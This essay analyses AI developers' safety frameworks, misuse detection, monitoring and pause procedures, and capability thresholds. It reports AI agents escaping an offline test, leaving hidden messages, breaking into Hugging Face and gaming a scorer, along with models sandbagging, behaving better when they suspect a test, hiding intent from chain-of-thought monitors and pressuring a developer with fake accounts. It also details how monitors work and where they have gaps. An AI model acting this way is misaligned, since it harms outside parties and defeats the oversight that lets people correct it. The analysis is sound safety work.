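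Only about one flag in a thousand is a true case. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 1%.

The total number of flags is therefore a poor trigger. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, the filter would produce 99 more flags, an increase of 0.1%. Nobody would notice that increase, because the number of false alarms varies by about 300 (the square root of 100,000) through chance. A 1% rise in ordinary traffic would add a thousand flags without any increase in misuse.

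A company can get a more useful number by checking the flags again. Suppose a slower and more expensive reviewer recognises 95% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 94 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. A further check of the same quality leaves 89 true cases and 10 false ones, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags are real. However, each stage loses some true cases. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but if a novelist's questions about poison mislead the filter, they may well mislead the next reviewer too.

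The first stage has to use little compute because it examines everything. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes activation probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, as a practical tool that developers already use. It also reports that in Google DeepMind's work on hacking requests, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Assuming a 99% detection rate may therefore be too optimistic for users who are trying to avoid detection.

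### What a fall in confirmed cases means

Some users spread their activity out or disguise its purpose. The number of cases that a company confirms therefore depends on how well it detects them:

confirmed cases = harmful conversations × share that the company detects.

If confirmed cases of misuse fall from 99 to 50, misuse may have halved, or the detection rate may have dropped from 99% to 50%. A company that relaxed its safeguards after such a fall could be rewarding users for hiding misuse better.

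To tell the difference, the company needs to measure its detection rate separately. It can plant simulated attacks and see how many its system catches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes tests of this kind for the company's internal monitoring, along with audits of current traffic. If the system still catches 99% of the planted attacks, the fall in misuse is more likely to be real. But planted attacks use only the disguises that the company's testers thought of.

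Random checks of unflagged conversations don't have this limitation, but they would rarely find anything, because in the example the filter missed one harmful conversation among almost 100 million. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining. This makes the search practical, but it could miss a conversation disguised well enough to fool the classifiers. Reports from victims, the police and other companies are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's filters.

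Coverage can also vary within a single product. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, the company's system can automatically stop some conversations but can only send alerts about others. It doesn't cover some requests at all, although other safety checks still apply to them. If customers moved from one kind of request to another, the number of alerts could fall even if the models behaved the same way.

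### Use inside the company

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its models' dangers and its protections against them. Its policy requires the report to cover any unreleased model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those covered in earlier reports. Using an unreleased model internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is enough to trigger this requirement.

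A regular report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that went into internal use the day after that date might therefore not appear in a published report for about seven months. To shorten this gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. A slow determination therefore delays publication.

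In response, Anthropic must publish an analysis, and it can keep using the model in the meantime. But it must explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Staff may take more care over a decision they expect to defend in public.

"Fully autonomous" leaves room for interpretation. A company could keep a person in the process to approve whatever the models produce. If one reviewer approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets less than a minute, and the research is close to autonomous even if the company doesn't call it that. The time reviewers spend on each change and the share they reject would be better indicators than whether a reviewer exists.

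The share of work that AI does is also easy to misread. Suppose that AI writes 90% of a company's code and that coding takes up 40% of its researchers' time. AI then does 36% of their work. Even if that part took no time, the researchers would work only 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as fast. For them to work twice as fast, AI would have to do at least half of their work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the rate of progress, and the company adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that rate. A company could quote the 36% to appear far from the threshold, or the 90% to impress investors.

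That threshold would also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Internal use gives some evidence of whether they could, but a company might keep people in jobs that its models could already do. For this stage, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

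### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped using one model and paused the training of others after an incident that no test score had predicted. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had intended the agents, which are models working on tasks by themselves, to work separately and offline. Instead, they left one another messages in a service that supplied software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for solutions to the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent investigation found that about 700 agents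 took part in the attack and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had several warnings, which the table lists using dates from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
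| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving credentials | Stopped the active ExploitGym tests and investigated |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the alert that stopped the tests came eight days after it began. OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the package service in July, but the leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed, and the agents built a new one within days. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew that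 OpenAI's models were responsible.

A trigger based on the test score would not have worked. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. A trigger tied to a model's release would also have failed, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

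On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said it needed the time to improve its safeguards, and cited no rule requiring the slowdown. The incident shows that an event can lead a company to pause, but a company under more commercial pressure might have chosen differently. By October, frontier training had resumed with stronger defences, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

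OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines for this documentation also cover investigating misalignment incidents.

### What nobody was watching

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors where it considered the risks highest, on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Pachocki told reporters that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a company monitors only where it expects danger, it leaves a model it underestimates unmonitored and gets no data that could correct the mistake.

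OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An early warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the tests continue after the June alert.

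Unmonitored activity can also be more dangerous than the activity a company monitors. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software used in its public products, their tendency to attack the infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. Suppose a company monitors 900,000 runs that have such protections, with one incident per 100,000 runs, but doesn't monitor another 100,000 runs that lack them, with one incident per 1,000. It would see 9 incidents and miss 100, but if it assumed the unmonitored runs were like the rest, it would expect to have missed only one.

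Outside investigators faced limits too. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and June and the decisions that followed them.

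### OpenAI's alert procedure

In August 2026, OpenAI described a new monitoring system with a fixed response to the most serious alerts. It works as follows:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
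3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, the on-call staff traced the network scanning to agents using an improvised message board, but still let the test run. Under the new rule, they could have continued only by showing that the alert was false, and their own findings suggested it was real. But the rule would have helped only if the system had given the alert the highest priority. People who want to avoid pauses now have a reason to argue for a narrow definition of a critical boundary, and the research teams that help judge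 an alert may be the ones whose work would stop.

The base-rate problem also applies here. If only one page in a thousand were real, staff would soon start clearing them out of habit. The automated investigators therefore have to remove most false alarms before anyone's 30 minutes begin.

The procedure allows up to an hour between detection and a pause, which is a long time when hundreds of agents are working at once. The pause itself takes little of that hour. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the control system fails. OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

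OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it also covers any other use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so monitoring 30% of this computation would add about 6% to the total cost. The company has not said what share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much activity is unmonitored, and OpenAI saves money by monitoring less.

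In November, OpenAI said that it now trains models in environments without internet access and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. An automatic stop suits this event because a model in an offline environment has no legitimate reason to be online. Messages between agents are harder to judge, because OpenAI also trains agents to work together.

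## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, and what follows

OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false. A decision about a whole model takes days or weeks and costs far more, but it too depends on who has the burden of proof. A company can wait until someone shows that the model has a dangerous ability, or it can act as soon as nobody can rule that ability out.

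### Two standards of proof

All three companies leave this decision to their own people: OpenAI's leadership, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and an unnamed governance body at Google. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust a way to question a decision afterwards.

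A simple calculation shows what each standard costs. Suppose that safeguards cost *C* whether or not the model turns out to need them, and that they prevent an expected harm *L* if it does. They are worth having when

probability that the model has the ability > *C* / *L*.

If safeguards and a delay would cost the water company $10 million, and a dangerous model released without them would cause $500 million of harm on average, the company should act once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 2%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would release a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous, accepting $250 million of expected harm to save $10 million.

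However, the company would not bear most of that harm. If it would lose only $20 million, through lawsuits and departing customers, acting becomes profitable for it only at a probability of 50%. Acting when nobody can rule out the ability brings the company's threshold closer to the 2% that would be right for everyone.

This stricter standard puts unnecessary restrictions on harmless models. The restrictions can also become permanent, because once models score highly on all the available tests, developers can't use those tests to rule out a danger. And the standard works only if a low score is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this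 was unlikely to have hidden much ability, but a low score on such a test is weak grounds for ruling out a danger.

A company can reduce these costs by matching its response to the probability. If restricting the model's network access costs $1 million and prevents half the harm, it is worth doing at a probability of 0.4%, which is far lower than the probability needed to justify delaying the release.

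### Triggers that fired before Astra

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). At the time, its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but had not concluded that it did.

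Anthropic could act on such limited evidence because it had been preparing for at least seven months. In October 2024, it had published plans for four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It also planned to require several people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard slightly by excluding sophisticated insiders from the thieves it had to guard against.

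In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology, a rating it also applied as a precaution.

OpenAI was still treating its models as High on a precautionary basis more than a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of the four tests OpenAI used. Because Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a success.

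| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The adjustment changes the result of the third test, which has 60 questions. Astra scored 38, and counting its refusals added 16. Excluding those 16 questions instead would give 38 of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, and that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

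The precaution has made Astra refuse more harmless biology requests, about 2.2% on OpenAI's tests compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, so the extra refusals seem justified if the model can in fact help novices.

After its cybersecurity and weapons alerts in 2025, Google did further analysis and concluded that no model had reached a Critical level. OpenAI has been unable to resolve its doubt about biology.

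In cybersecurity, OpenAI had an early sign that its models were approaching High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. At the August-to-November rate, scores would have reached the maximum in another six weeks. OpenAI has since retired the test as saturated, so its scores could not have provided a similar early sign for Critical.

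On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which it defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

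Anthropic therefore published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the judgement was doubtful and much of the response no longer depended on it. But Anthropic had handled a similar doubt differently in 2025, when it added new protections for Opus 4 because it had difficulty ruling out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It had similar difficulty ruling out the research threshold for Opus 4.6, but found that the model was below it. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the research threshold.

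### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

By early August 2026, OpenAI was already tightening the security of its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee had told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to make these changes. A few days of tests then showed a large advance in hacking skills in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

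OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also extended monitoring to all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Eleven days later, it still had "a significant number of workloads" on hold because their systems did not yet meet the requirements.

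Meanwhile, OpenAI tested what Astra could do, including with ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts lets it run code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest reasoning setting.

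OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned some of the answers in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different V8 flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

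The new test made memorisation a much less likely explanation for Astra's lead. But it mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold requires a model to find unknown ones in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or to carry out new kinds of attack by itself. Two other sources of evidence matched the threshold's wording more closely.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in. They supervised the work but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

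Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on hacking tests, got less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that the share solved rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the highest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve such challenges, since one that could solve 35% of them would fail all seven about 5% of the time.

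On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, a rating that required more of the company than High. A reluctant company could have cited either the word "many" in the threshold or Irregular's results as an excuse to keep the model at High.

OpenAI relied on test scores to conclude that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was under the indicative threshold. With so few bugs, the range within two standard errors of that score is about 65% to 91%. To rule out High, a company would have to check that even 91% was below its threshold. For the same model, OpenAI thus based its decisions on doubt in biology, demonstrated attacks in cybersecurity, and a score below the threshold in self-improvement.

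### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. It delayed parts of the work, continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls, and held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions. On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, with that run already under way again, and released the model on 3 September.

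This order is defensible. OpenAI began to act on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had an internal report on Astra's safeguards, which the Safety Advisory Group used in its recommendation and the leadership judged sufficient. If that report specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing before it was formally required to halt.

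But the public framework still contained no Critical standard against which outsiders could check the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report, partly because the details could help attackers. If the duty to halt begins only with a formal rating, a company can avoid a halt by postponing the rating until its safeguards are ready. That does little harm if the company restricts the model in the meantime, as OpenAI partly did, but the wording does not require this.

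OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried 20 such prompts would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model, if each worked independently. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, account-level checks and monitoring that can stop a task, and limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also ran tests that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of them, and Astra never did.

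Some evidence was less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet. Both findings can be true because the tests put the model in different situations, but together they make a weaker case for release than OpenAI's tests did alone.

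The restrictions also hindered people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws. OpenAI's monitoring could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

Outside reactions to the slowdown were fairly positive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a good sign and argued that companies need as much time as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities got ahead of safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the effort was legitimate but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside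 a company. Freedman also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, so the company also had a commercial reason to slow down.

That same month, by contrast, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold and no longer promises a pause, so it would not have required the same response if Anthropic had found what OpenAI found in Astra.

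### AISI's test in December

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published strong outside evidence about the Critical rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reviewed the design.

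| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Eleven successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded in three-quarters of attempts would have only about a 4% chance of such a run. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. This behaviour is close to the framework's description of a model that plans and carries out new attacks given only a general goal.

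The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All the runs also used the same network, so they show that the models were reliable there but are weaker evidence about other networks. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which suggests that the difference between the generations is real.

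This confirmation came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. If OpenAI had waited for such strong outside proof before strengthening its safeguards, the public would have spent that time using a Critical model with weaker safeguards. Waiting to release the model until outsiders had tested it this thoroughly would have been safer, but would have delayed the release by almost three months.

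GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network almost three times as fast as its predecessor, at about 40% of the cost, which would let an attacker with a fixed budget attempt more than twice as many break-ins. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so such an improvement triggers no further response.

### How much warning the triggers gave

The table compares the four cases in which a company strengthened its safeguards. The earliest date in each row is when the company first made its preparations or warning signs public, so it may have known sooner.

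| Case | First sign or preparation | Decision to act | Stronger safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | October 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, High in biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | November 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Early August 2026 | 7 August 2026, confirmed 1 September | 3 September 2026 |

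In the cases from 2025 and early 2026, the companies began preparing safeguards between one and seven months before they released the model that needed them. For Astra, OpenAI had only a few days between the results that worried it and its first decision, and then 27 days until release. It managed this partly because it was adding to safeguards it had built for High models and to the security work that followed the Hugging Face break-in. A company starting from nothing would have needed much longer.

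The High rating in February could have served as an early warning of Critical, six months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon for hacking tasks would more than double in six months. OpenAI would therefore have needed to start work on Critical safeguards soon after its first High rating to have them ready by August.

OpenAI put the safeguards in place before it released Astra, which was in time for people outside the company but too late for its own internal use. It paused activities that fell short of its new requirements, so Astra must already have been doing such work, and for some time the company had been running a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. Testing the finished model cannot prevent this. To protect its own systems and those of others, a developer has to test partly trained versions, or apply the stricter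 controls from the start of training if it expects the model to be close to the threshold.

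## When the model under test changes its behaviour

Most triggers depend on tests, and a test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would elsewhere. Suppose the water company's model can solve 30 of the 40 exercises but deliberately fails 18 of those. It scores 12, so the alert at 20 doesn't go off and the company releases the model. Or suppose the testers leave a password for the pumps on the simulated network to see whether the model uses it without permission. The model recognises the trap and ignores the password. The company then gives the model access to a real utility, where it finds a similar password and uses it.

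A model may deliberately fail an ability test, which is called sandbagging, so its score understates what it can do. It may also behave well only when observed, which makes the results of a conduct test look too good. A high score on an ability test is more informative than a low one, unless the model cheated or memorised the answers, because a model can't show a skill it lacks. In a conduct test, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour.

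Many experiments show only that models can hide their abilities when researchers tell or train them to. A developer acting in good faith has more to fear from spontaneous cases, where nobody asked for the behaviour or meant to train it.

### Hidden ability

In the 2024 paper *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues gave early evidence that models can sandbag on request. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were able to follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary questions normally. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password.

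Later that year, Apollo Research tested a case closer to spontaneous underperformance, in which it gave models a reason to fail but did not tell them to. The models took an arithmetic test and could find a document explaining that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34% with this document and 99% with a version that described a reward for a good result. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still relevant because every safety framework attaches unwelcome consequences to high scores, and models can read the frameworks.

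In December 2025, AISI published a test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't reliably tell them from the honest ones. Methods that used only a model's answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Further training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

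That ambiguity matters less for a capability trigger than for deciding whether to trust the model. If the water company's model scores 12 before such training and 31 after it, the company should act on the score of 31, whether the model was hiding its skill or the testers had failed to draw it out.

### Models that suspect a test

A model usually has to suspect that it is being tested before it can change its behaviour for the test. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found in pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

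The 96% includes runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test and then acted as it would have anyway. Anthropic used a narrower measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a second model judges whether awareness of a test affected the tested model's behaviour. A transcript counts only if the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because a company can't correct a test result for a bias whose direction it doesn't know.

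One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
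|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is the general-release version of Mythos 5.2. Nobody instructed it to behave better, so the change was spontaneous in the sense used here. The figures may also understate the problem, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some of the runs that lacked the sentence. If it suspected one in half of those runs and took the shortcut in 7% of that half, it must have taken the shortcut in 61% of the other half to average 34%, which would be no improvement on Fable 5.1. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, which fits the suspicion that it behaves best where the trap is obvious.

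OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. peralice's sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the two findings are compatible. Developers should therefore find out whether a model suspects it is being tested and also what it believes the test is about.

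Experiments on a model's internal activity provide some evidence that suspicion of being tested causes the better behaviour. Anthropic identified features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that had become stronger during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic damped these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Damping can disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so the increase in misbehaviour might partly be a side effect, but an increase is what one would expect if suspicion had been restraining the model's behaviour.

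Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in 2025, when they trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may have been limited to tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) acknowledge in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of similar tests.

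Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

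Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real therefore looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result, since the newest models consider whether they are being tested nearly every time.

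### How training can hide what it should remove

Many developers read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is cheating or planning something forbidden. Training can unintentionally make this indicator less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but after too much of it the model kept cheating and hid its intent.

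A company that counted only the cheating it could read in the model's reasoning would have thought the training far more successful than it was, as in Hochberg's model of concealed cheating. To notice the error, a developer also has to detect cheating from the model's work, for instance by testing whether a program solves the problem or only satisfies the checker. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

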